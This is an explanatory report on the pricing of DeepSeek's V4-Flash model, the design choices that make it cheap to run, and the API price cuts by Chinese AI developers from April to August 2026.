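# DeepSeek V4-Flash and China's AI model price war of August 2026

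## How AI models are priced, and who competes in China

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the official version of DeepSeek V4-Flash, an AI language model that reads and writes text and computer code, on 31 July 2026. Gulf Times' *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), a Reuters story, cited a research firm's finding that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. News reports interpreted the release as a price cut meant to win back market share. Three days after the release, Alibaba, a far larger Chinese company, unveiled its biggest model to date. Within three weeks DeepSeek had raised its prices severalfold, and in September it cut them again.

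### What a customer pays for

Most people use these models through a chat app. Companies that build a model into their own software use its API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets a program send text to the model and get text back. The model's developer publishes a list price for this service, and the price war was over these list prices.

Developers charge for AI models by the token and usually quote prices per million tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A long word may take several tokens. For OpenAI's ChatGPT, 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*).

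Input and output have separate prices. Input is the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far, all of which the customer sends. Output is the model's reply, and it costs more because the model has to produce it one token at a time, while it can process a long input in large blocks.

Input is either cached or uncached. A provider that has just processed a text can store the result and reuse it if the same text is sent again. Input is cached (a "cache hit") when the provider can reuse a stored result, and uncached (a "cache miss") when it must process the text afresh. DeepSeek (2024) introduced a separate price for cache hits in August 2024, at $0.014 per million tokens, and estimated the possible saving at 90%. The American company OpenAI also discounts cached input, by up to 95%.

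Only a repeated beginning counts as a hit, according to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*. If a first request consists of passages A and B, and a second of A, B and C, the customer pays the low price for A and B and the full price for C. If the second request instead consists of A and C, it gets no hit, but the system then detects that both requests began with A and stores A for a third. Conversations fit this rule well because each new message is sent with all the earlier ones before it, in the same order. A program that puts the current time at the top of every request would prevent hits on everything below it. DeepSeek does not guarantee hits, and it usually clears unused text within a few hours to a few days.

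The bill is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind, then summed:

cost = (cached input × cached price) + (uncached input × uncached price) + (output × output price)

### Why agents reread so much

The distinction between cached and uncached input matters a great deal for agents, though little for single questions. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, it might open a file, run a test, read the error message, edit the file and try again. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, the agent's software resends the whole record of the session at every step.

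If an agent takes 100 steps and each one adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the first request holds 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. The requests total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million input tokens, although the final record is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the input.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect by running eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Input outweighs output even more in records from working systems. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers four commercial services and reports from 52 input tokens per output token in a research service to 357 in a coding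 service. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes one company's use of a coding agent with Anthropic's Opus model, which took in 15.31 billion tokens and produced 20.2 million. The provider had 99.3% of that input in its cache, compared with 86.4% when the company ran GLM, a Chinese model, on its own machines.

A session of moderate size can serve as a yardstick for comparing price lists. Let an agent send 10 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and write 100,000 tokens of output. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged the following for V4-Flash:

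| Kind of token | Quantity | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9 million | $0.0028 | $0.0252 |
| Uncached input | 1 million | $0.14 | $0.1400 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $0.28 | $0.0280 |
| Total | 10.1 million | | $0.1932 |

The standard session thus cost about $0.19. Both assumptions tend to overstate the cost for a coding agent, which would normally have more of its input cached and write less per token read.

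The session's cost depends heavily on how much of its input is cached. It would have been $1.43 with no cached input and about $0.07 with 99% cached. Headline prices don't show this, and newspapers have confused cached and uncached prices. The Star's *China's DeepSeek prices new V4 AI model at 97% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5* gave $0.14 as DeepSeek's minimum input price after a cut to the price of cache hits, but $0.14 was V4-Flash's price for uncached input, fifty times the cached price. The same article put cached input for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $0.50 per million tokens. At that rate, the session's 9 million cached tokens alone would cost $4.50, compared with about 2.5 cents at DeepSeek.

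Much of the cost of using a coding agent can come from rereading old text. *TokTier* (2026) analyzes 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two American coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Cached input made up 59.5% of the cost of those sessions. It makes up only 13% in the standard session, where most of the cost is uncached input, because DeepSeek's discount for cached input was so steep. But much uncached input is old text too. In the *TokTier* data, the cached share of a request fell from 96% when the agent had paused for less than a minute to 17% after a pause of more than an hour, so a developer who returns after a long break pays full price for the model to reread most of the earlier text. If the standard session grew like the 100-step example, only some 200,000 of its million uncached tokens would be new, and rereading old text, cached and uncached, would account for about 14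 of the 19 cents.

List prices also leave out how many tokens a model needs. Bai and colleagues found that, on identical tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models tested and had the lowest accuracy. These are all older models, but newer ones can also combine a low price per token with a high bill. Analysts therefore also compare cost per task, the average bill for completing one benchmark task. A single run is a poor guide to this average, since the most expensive of four attempts at the same problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

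### The companies

A developer's list price is not always the only price for its model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a developer that charges far more than its model costs to run will arguably lose customers to these other sellers. Most of the Chinese developers publish the weights of their leading models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. A July 2026 list of open models in *Release Note*, from the American cloud company DigitalOcean, includes V4-Flash and models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi that are available on its service. ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Hy3 are not on the list, but their weights may still be public, since a cloud company chooses which models to offer.

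The competitors differ most in what they can live on while prices are low. Four of them are large companies for which AI models are one product among many:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and New York.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, develops Hy3. Its shares trade in Hong Kong.
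- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops Doubao, the name of both its models and its chatbot. It has no stock market listing.
- Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars with a Hong Kong listing, develops the MiMo models.

DeepSeek has no comparable business of its own, but it has had the backing of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by mathematical models and is run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026), High-Flyer could pay for years of research without outside money. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first external funding round. Some reports said it did so to keep researchers whom rivals were luring away with stock options. Liang invested the most, 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion). Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors, also invested but received no voting rights.

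DeepSeek was still a private company when the price war began. In September it reportedly hired a securities firm to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports that by October DeepSeek was raising a further 80 to 100 billion yuan in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

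The remaining three are start-ups funded mainly by their AI business and their investors. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, develops the Kimi models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), it reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September 2026. Euronews reported a target date of early 2027 and a valuation of $50 billion. Z.ai, also in Beijing, develops the GLM models, though many sources still use its older name, Zhipu. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops models of the same name.

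Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion ($555.5 million) on 8 January and MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion ($615.5 million) a day later, according to KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing*. As listed companies they must publish accounts, so they are the easiest of the specialists to examine for damage from low prices. They are probably also among the most exposed to it. Before the listings, The Information pointed out that neither had an older, profitable business to support it, unlike Alibaba, or DeepSeek with its hedge fund. MiniMax had revenue of 539 million yuan in 2025 and an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan, more than three times its revenue, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

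### The price war of 2024 and the R1 shock

Several of these companies had fought over prices before. In May 2024 DeepSeek launched an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, at 2 yuan per million output tokens. A price war followed within a week, according to Zhao (2024) in *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market!*. On 15 May ByteDance priced Doubao at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it claimed was 99% below the industry average for business customers. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reports that Baidu, the search engine company, responded four hours later by making two of its smaller models free.

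Tencent and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, joined in the next day. Tencent made its smallest model free and cut another's input price by almost 88% and its output price by 50%, according to Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. iFlytek's advertised price of 0.21 yuan covered only 10,000 input tokens, so a million cost 21 yuan, about 26 times Doubao's price.

DeepSeek's role in starting the price cuts is less certain than the usual account suggests, though the dates fit. Lim, writing during the cuts, began with ByteDance and did not mention DeepSeek, and described ByteDance as announcing a price for Doubao, not lowering one. ByteDance may have planned a low price anyway. Lim also saw the cuts as part of a wider pattern, with Chinese companies fighting similar price wars in cloud computing and electric cars, where they accepted steep discounts to gain market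 share.

DeepSeek-V2's output price of 2 yuan was about $0.28 at the exchange rate of the time, the same as V4-Flash's output price in July 2026. DeepSeek's cheapest output therefore did not clearly get cheaper over those two years, although the model behind it became far more capable. Cached input, which had no separate price when V2 appeared, did get cheaper. V4-Flash's price for it was $0.0028, a fifth of the cached-input price DeepSeek introduced in August 2024.

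DeepSeek became famous outside China more for the low cost of building its models than for the low price of using them. In December 2024 it released V3, which it claimed to have trained with just $5.6 million worth of computing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this a "joke of a budget" (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek then released R1, which reasons step by step before answering and matched OpenAI's equivalent model. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. At one point technology stocks had lost $1 trillion in total. The market eventually recovered, but Reuters still mentioned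 the selloff in its report on V4-Flash eighteen months later.

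## The design that makes V4-Flash cheap to run

DeepSeek first became famous for training models cheaply, but with the V4 series it concentrated on making them cheap to run. On 24 April 2026 it released previews of two V4 models, the small V4-Flash and the much larger V4-Pro. Both can take in up to a million tokens at once, and DeepSeek (2026) presented them as the start of an "era of cost-effective 1M context length". Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the design in enough detail to work out where most of the savings come from.

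### Mixture of experts

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (43 in V4-Flash). Each layer transforms the list by multiplying it with the model's parameters. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter for every token. Adding parameters generally makes such a model more capable, but also increases the computation needed for each token it reads or writes.

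A mixture of experts weakens that link. Each layer of V4-Flash contains 257 small networks called experts, one of which processes every token. A router picks the six of the other 256 that best match the token, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule assigns experts to each item in the model's vocabulary. The remaining 250 experts do not process that token.

The dimensions in the technical report show how much this saves. Each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 2,048 parameters, about 25 million in total. The model has 257 experts in each of its 43 layers, and together they hold about 278 billion of its 284 billion parameters. A token passes through only seven experts per layer, which hold 7.6 billion parameters across all layers. Adding the parts that every token uses, such as attention, gives roughly the 13 billion active parameters that DeepSeek states, less than 5%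 of the model.

Each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. V4-Flash therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token, not counting attention to earlier text. A dense model of the same size would need 568 billion.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
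| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 257 | 385 |
| Experts that process each token, per layer | 7 | 7 |
| Operations per token, without looking back | about 26 billion | about 98 billion |

V4-Flash is also smaller than the model it replaced, V3.2, which was DeepSeek's main model until April and has 685 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). In DeepSeek's internal tests of the two models before post-training, V4-Flash still beat V3.2 on most benchmarks. Its smaller size does weaken some results, however. DeepSeek found V4-Flash well behind V4-Pro on tests of factual knowledge, because a model with fewer parameters retains fewer facts, and also behind on the hardest agent tasks.

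A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. Any token may need any expert, so the provider has to keep all 284 billion parameters loaded. The vLLM project, which makes open-source software for running models on servers, gives example set-ups that use four Nvidia B200 chips for V4-Flash and eight for V4-Pro.

The design also works best with heavy traffic. Once a chip has loaded an expert's parameters from memory, it can apply them to many tokens in little extra time, but each selectable expert receives on average only one token in 43. A company running the model for a few employees would load many experts to process only one or two tokens each. A provider with thousands of simultaneous requests can send every expert many tokens at once, which arguably gives large sellers of an open-weight model a cost advantage over customers who run it themselves.

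Large providers face a different problem because they spread the experts over many chips, and moving tokens between chips takes time. DeepSeek wrote software that handles the experts in small groups, so the chips compute with one group while the data for the next arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that lack this overlap. DeepSeek tested the method on chips from Nvidia and China's Huawei.

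### The memory of earlier text

Experts process each token separately. Another part of each layer, called attention, combines information from earlier tokens. It computes a key and a value for every token. The key is used for matching, and the value holds the information to pass on. For each new token, attention compares the token with the earlier keys and adds up the corresponding values, weighting each by how well its key matches.

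The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the provider stores them in a key-value cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. But the cache grows with the text, and the model has to read from it at every step. The vLLM team estimates that a 61-layer model built like V3.2 would need 83.9 GiB (90 gigabytes) for a million-token cache stored as 16-bit numbers.

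Cache size limits how many customers can share a chip. All customers use the same parameters, so the more requests run together, the less work per request goes into loading those parameters from memory. But each request needs its own cache, and once the caches fill the memory, the chip can't take any more requests. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, reports that DeepSeek's servers often handle far fewer requests at once than their arithmetic units could manage, partly because cache space is limited and partly because too few requests arrive.

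### Compressed and sparse attention

V4 shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Its layers alternate between two methods:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry, a weighted average whose weights the model learns. Each average draws on eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. A small component called the indexer then scores the entries for relevance to the new token, and attention reads only the best 512. A million-token text has 250,000 merged entries, of which attention thus reads about 0.2%.
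- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves only about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, few enough for attention to read them all.

Merging loses some detail, and the most recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one. Each layer therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which DeepSeek calls a sliding window. The first two layers of V4-Flash use only this window.

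Merging entries saves memory. For 128 tokens, two ordinary layers would store 256 entries. Two V4 layers, one of each type, store 32 and 1, about an eighth as many in total. DeepSeek also stores most of each entry in 8-bit numbers, which nearly halves the size of the cache compared with 16-bit numbers. Computation still rises with the length of the text because the indexer has to score every merged entry, but it uses 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little compute.

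DeepSeek estimates that, for a text of one million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its cache, while V4-Pro needs 27% and 10%. The V4-Flash figures appear in the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4*, and the paper's summary gives the V4-Pro figures for that model alone. Accounts of V4 often apply V4-Pro's figures too broadly. vLLM's page *DeepSeek V4 Flash* assigns them to V4-Flash, and Nvidia applies them to the whole V4 family. This mistake makes V4-Flash look 2.7 times as demanding in computation as DeepSeek estimates.

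The two cache figures differ mainly because V4-Flash has 43 layers, 70% as many as V4-Pro's 61. Both models merge tokens at the same rates and store entries of the same size.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on V4-Flash's September successor, reports that the successor's cache takes 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of what V4-Flash's takes. V4-Flash would then need about 3.6 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would take 3.6 gigabytes, compared with about 50 gigabytes for V3.2. The agent that took 100 steps and built up a record of 200,000 tokens would need 0.7 gigabytes by the end of its session. Chips with 100 gigabytes of free memory could hold about 140 such sessions with V4-Flash, compared with about 10 with V3.2.

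The reduction in cache size applies to most long texts, because both models' caches grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. The reduction in computation depends more on length, because attention accounts for less of the computation in short texts. In those texts, V4-Flash's advantage comes mostly from having fewer active parameters. Cheng and colleagues note that the average text in practice is still well below a million tokens, so the typical reduction in computation is probably smaller than 90%.

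Compression could also make the model worse at finding details in a long text. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro on MRCR, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model must retrieve one passage from a long conversation containing several similar ones. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model can evidently use heavy compression and still have good recall. But the scores compare whole models, so they don't measure how much the compression itself reduced accuracy.

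### Low-precision weights

V4-Flash would take up 568 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. DeepSeek instead stores the experts' parameters in a 4-bit format called FP4 and most others in 8 bits. According to Willison, the download is 160 gigabytes for V4-Flash and 865 for V4-Pro.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. The format compensates by giving each block of 32 parameters a shared scale factor, but rounding a finished model's parameters this coarsely can still degrade the model. DeepSeek therefore also rounded the parameters during post-training, so the model learned to work with the rounded values.

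Smaller parameters fit on fewer chips and take less time to load from memory, which is often what slows a model down when it writes. They do not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, which have the same peak speed for multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number as for multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* suggests that future hardware could in theory do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

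### Why cached input can sell for a fiftieth of the price

DeepSeek charges less for cached input than for uncached input because it can reuse the key-value cache. To read new input, the model runs every token through its layers and computes the keys and values. DeepSeek then saves these in compressed form on solid-state disks, which cost far less per byte than the memory on AI chips. When another request starts with the same text, the servers load the saved entries, reading about 3.6 kilobytes per token instead of performing at least 26 billion operations.

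The sliding window's entries are uncompressed and exist in every layer, so saving them for all tokens would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. But the model needs only the entries for the last 128 tokens to continue from a given point. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three options: save all the window entries, save the most recent ones at intervals, or save none and recompute them when needed. With the last option, V4-Flash would have to reprocess about 5,500 tokens (128 for each of 43 layers) at every cache hit.

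*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this recomputation took too much computing power in production, so DeepSeek instead saved the window at the end of the customer's input and again at the end of the model's reply. Even so, the window entries took up nearly half of the disk cache.

This choice helps explain an odd rule of DeepSeek's cache. If one request consists of passages A and B and a later one consists of A and C, the later request gets no cache hit, although the compressed entries for A are already on disk. The model can't continue from the end of A because no window was saved there. In its customer guide, DeepSeek also attributes the rule to the sliding window.

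Disk storage also let DeepSeek's V4 servers keep both kinds of entry for more than 72 hours under typical workloads. But the American coding agents in the *TokTier* data had little of their input cached after a pause of more than an hour. A developer who returns to a session the next morning could well still get DeepSeek's low price.

Reuse still costs DeepSeek money because it has to buy disks and network links to store and move the entries. Once loaded, the entries also occupy scarce chip memory until the request ends. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists all of these as obstacles to cheaper service, along with the computation for new input. The successor's design cut that computation by nearly half. Uncached input was also the largest item in the standard session's bill, so customers had the most to gain from a lower price for it.

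### Drafting several tokens at once

For each token of output the chip has to load the active parameters and consult the cache, and on a lightly used chip the arithmetic units spend much of that time idle. Speculative decoding makes use of the idle time. A small draft module guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps those before the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. The average time per token is

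time per token = (drafting time + checking time) / tokens gained per round

The main model accepts a guessed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model assigns to the token and q is the probability the draft module assigned to it. This rule, together with a correction after each rejection, ensures that the output follows exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written alone, so customers get text faster with no loss of quality.

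DeepSeek's draft module for V4, called DSpark, consists of three extra mixture-of-experts layers and proposes up to five tokens. It does most of the computation for all five in parallel, which is fast but can produce guesses that don't fit together. For example, if "of course" and "no problem" are both likely replies, a purely parallel module may propose "of problem". DSpark therefore has a small component that adjusts each guess to fit the one before it.

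Wrong guesses matter little when a chip has spare capacity, but on a busy chip they take up capacity that could have produced tokens for other customers. The vLLM team (2026) warns that with 256 requests at once, enough rejected guesses can significantly reduce a chip's total output. DSpark estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and has the main model check fewer guesses as traffic rises. The method works better on code than on conversation because code is more predictable. In tests on a small Qwen model, with up to seven guesses per round, DSpark gained an average of 5.1 tokens per round on code and 3.5 on chat.

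Cheng and colleagues compared DSpark with DeepSeek's previous module, which guessed only one token ahead, on the company's live traffic. When each user was guaranteed 80 tokens per second, the V4-Flash servers produced 51% more text in total with DSpark. When total output was held equal, each user received text 60% to 85% faster. The paper also reports 661% more output at 120 tokens per second, but the researchers caution against reading this as a typical gain, since the old module could serve very few users at that speed. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running models, tested V4-Flash on Nvidia's H200 chips with 1 to 256 simultaneous requests and also found DSpark clearly faster than both the older method and no drafting.

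If the same chips produce 51% more text, each output token costs about a third less. That would lower the total cost of the standard session by only about 5%, because most of the cost of running an agent is for input.

DeepSeek's own service had used the DSpark draft module since about two weeks after the April preview, so the module did not make the July version cheaper to run than the preview already was. But the download of the official version, V4-Flash-0731, did include it. Crusoe's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a copy of DeepSeek's description of the model, confirms that the official version has the preview's structure with the draft module attached. The July retraining changed the parameter values but not the design, so the April efficiency figures still apply.

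The attached module also explains why some pages list 304 billion parameters for V4-Flash, when the main model has 284 billion. Nvidia (2026) lists 304 billion in total and 13 billion active. Rarri's page for *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4*, a modified copy of the model, lists three draft layers in addition to the 43 main ones. The experts in one layer hold about 6.5 billion parameters, so those in the three draft layers add 19.4 billion. The draft layers' attention parts account for the small remaining difference.

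### Lower costs and the selling price

These figures are good evidence that V4-Flash costs much less to run than V3.2, especially on the long records that agents produce. Most of the figures come from DeepSeek, but the weights are public, so outsiders can check the sizes and run their own speed tests, as LMSYS did.

The estimates count operations and bytes, and converting them into a cost in dollars is much harder. A 90% cut in operations does not cut the bill by 90%, because memory, disks and networks also cost money. The cost of a token also depends on what DeepSeek pays for chips and electricity and on how much of the day its chips are busy. Research and training are additional costs. A company that is short of chips may also charge more than its running costs require, to limit demand.

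The differences between DeepSeek's July prices for V4-Pro and V4-Flash roughly follow the differences in their running costs. Uncached input and output were each 3.1 times as expensive on V4-Pro, which has 3.8 times as many active parameters. The cost of cached input depends on the size of the cache, and hence on the number of layers. V4-Pro has 1.4 times as many layers, and its cached input was only 1.3 times as expensive. This may be partly coincidence, and it doesn't show whether DeepSeek was selling tokens above or below cost, because the ratios would be the same if every price were half the cost of production or twice it.

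## April to July 2026: the first round of price cuts

DeepSeek released its V4 previews while other Chinese developers were raising prices. Z.ai had raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). In early April it priced its new GLM-5.1 model 8% to 17% above the older GLM-5 Turbo. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026) reported that shares in Z.ai, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas, rose almost 19% at one point during trading on the news.

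Moonshot also charged more for its newest model, Kimi K2.6, which cost 6.5 yuan per million uncached input tokens and 27 yuan per million output tokens, compared with 4 and 21 yuan for Kimi K2.5. TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* ("Zhipu raises prices, DeepSeek cuts them") attributes both the price increases and the cuts to the high cost of computing. Some developers raised prices to stay in business, while others cut them to get more people building on their models.

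### DeepSeek's launch prices and the April cuts

On 24 April V4-Flash went on sale at $0.14 per million tokens of uncached input and $0.28 for output, and V4-Pro at $1.74 and $3.48. Willison compared these with American prices the same day and found V4-Flash the cheapest of the small models and V4-Pro the cheapest of the large ones. The next cheapest small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, cost $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. Among the large models, output cost $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $30 for GPT-5.5.

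DeepSeek's existing customers had been paying 3 yuan per million output tokens for V3.2. V4-Flash cost only 2 yuan, but V4-Pro cost 24 yuan, eight times as much as V3.2, and BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Slashes Prices by 75%* reports complaints about V4-Pro's price. DeepSeek attributed the high price to a shortage of high-end computing capacity, according to Geo News (2026), and expected to lower it sharply later in the year, when Huawei would deliver more AI hardware. V4-Pro's output cost 12 times as much as V4-Flash's at launch, though it has only 3.8 times as many active parameters, so the price probably did include a large premium for scarcity.

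The premium lasted one day. On Saturday 25 April, DeepSeek took 75% off every V4-Pro price in a promotion that was to run until 5 May. The next day it cut the price of cached input by 90% for V4-Flash as well as V4-Pro, and The Star reported that this second cut was permanent from the start. The table gives the resulting prices in dollars per million tokens, and its last column shows the cost of the standard agent session.

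| Model and date | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Standard session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 24 April | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| V4-Flash, from 26 April | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.19 |
| V4-Pro, 24 April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $3.39 |
| V4-Pro, 25 April | $0.03625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.85 |
| V4-Pro, from 26 April | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.55 |

V4-Flash's two most quoted prices, for uncached input and output, did not change, but the standard session became 54% cheaper. At launch, cached input made up 60% of that session's bill, even though its price was already only a fifth of the uncached price. Super Jarvis's *DeepSeek V4 Price* lists that cached price as $0.028, taken from DeepSeek's price list.

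One cut reduced V4-Pro's price for cached input to a quarter and the other to a tenth, so together they lowered it by 97.5% in two days, from 1 yuan to 0.025 yuan. Most reports missed this because they took the earlier price from the wrong day. SuanNi, in *Xiaomi Slashes Token Prices by Up to 99%*, gives the original price as 0.1 yuan, and Geo News uses the same figure for the bottom of the old price range, but that was the undiscounted price after the Sunday cut. BestHub, writing between the two cuts, listed cached input at 0.25 yuan with the 75% discount applied, so the launch price must have been 1 yuan.

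Even after the discount, V4-Pro cost 6 yuan per million output tokens, twice as much as V3.2, DeepSeek's previous main model. But it was far cheaper than the American models it competed with. The standard session would have cost $12.50 on GPT-5.5, about 22 times as much as on the discounted V4-Pro.

Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics quoted in The Star, thought DeepSeek was after business customers, developers and users of agents. The price cut for cached input fits that view, since it benefits agents most. Hu expected little effect on top models such as GPT-5.5. Investors were more worried about DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. MiniMax's shares, which had already lost about 9%, fell about 10% more on 27 April, the first trading day after the cuts, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026). Z.ai's shares also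 fell, less than three weeks after jumping on news of a price rise. The model launch may have caused part of these falls, since a stronger competitor would hurt both companies whatever it charged.

### The discount becomes permanent

DeepSeek let the V4-Pro promotion run past 5 May to the end of the month. On 22 May it announced that the discounted prices would become the standard ones. *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts* (Cheng, 2026) lists them as 0.025 yuan for cached input and 3 yuan for uncached input. Output stayed at 6 yuan.

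No customer's bill fell that day, because customers had been paying these prices since 26 April. But The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated* treated the announcement as an escalation, and later accounts date the price war from it. The permanence mattered because a software company that builds a product on an API has to estimate what it will pay next year, and a promotion with an end date is of little use for that. Competitors can also wait for a promotion to end, but they have to assume that a new list price will stay. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research called the cut "permanent rather than promotional" and saw it as DeepSeek passing on a gain in efficiency to customers.

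Efficiency alone does not explain the timing, since V4-Pro's design had not changed between its launch and May. DeepSeek did not say whether it had received more Huawei chips. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) pointed out that the company was looking for its first outside investors, at a valuation of about $44 billion. Rapid growth in use would have helped it in those talks, though none of the reports offers direct evidence that this was the motive. By Caixin's comparison, the permanent cut left DeepSeek's flagship at about $0.44 for uncached input, less than half the $0.95 charged for Kimi, a leading Chinese rival.

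The change from a promotional price to a list price also caused lasting confusion. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) checked price-tracking websites against DeepSeek's own page on 5 August and found that some still listed $1.74 and $3.48 for V4-Pro, four times what customers were paying.

### How rivals answered

Rivals changed their prices in several ways over the next month, and few of them touched the list price of a leading text model.

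| Date | Company | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max at half price, with some free daily use | Promotion |
| 27 May | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 models cut by up to 99% | Permanent list price, plus new billing rules |
| 1 June | MiniMax | New M3 model sold by the token and by subscription | Billing method |
| 12 June | Moonshot | Bonus of up to 30% on prepaid credit | Promotion, to 2 July |
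| 15 June | Tencent | MiniMax-M3 at half price on Tencent's cloud platform | Reseller's price |
| 16 June | ByteDance | Cheaper, smaller video model | List price of a new product |
| 23 June | Alibaba | Qwen up to 80% off overnight on Qoder | Promotion on one platform |

Xiaomi made the only cut that matched DeepSeek's in both size and permanence. From midnight on 27 May, it charged the same prices for MiMo-V2.5-Pro as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro: 0.025 yuan for cached input, 3 yuan for uncached input and 6 yuan for output. *Xiaomi MiMo Price Cut Technical Optimizations* (lzwjava, 2026), a machine-written summary of Xiaomi's newsletter, lists the smaller MiMo-V2.5 at 0.02, 1 and 2 yuan, the same prices as V4-Flash.

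The 99% figure can only apply to cached input. If Xiaomi had cut its output price by 99% to reach 6 yuan, it would previously have charged 600 yuan, or almost $90, per million tokens, three times as much as GPT-5.5. A 99% cut to 0.025 yuan implies an old price of about 2.5 yuan, which is plausible. As with DeepSeek, the largest percentage cut was for cached input, which is text the model has already processed.

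Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) set out two further billing changes. The company stopped charging different rates for inputs of different lengths. It also let subscribers to its Token Plan, a package of prepaid use, consume five to eight times as much for the same fee, equivalent to a price cut of 80% to 88% for those who used their whole allowance.

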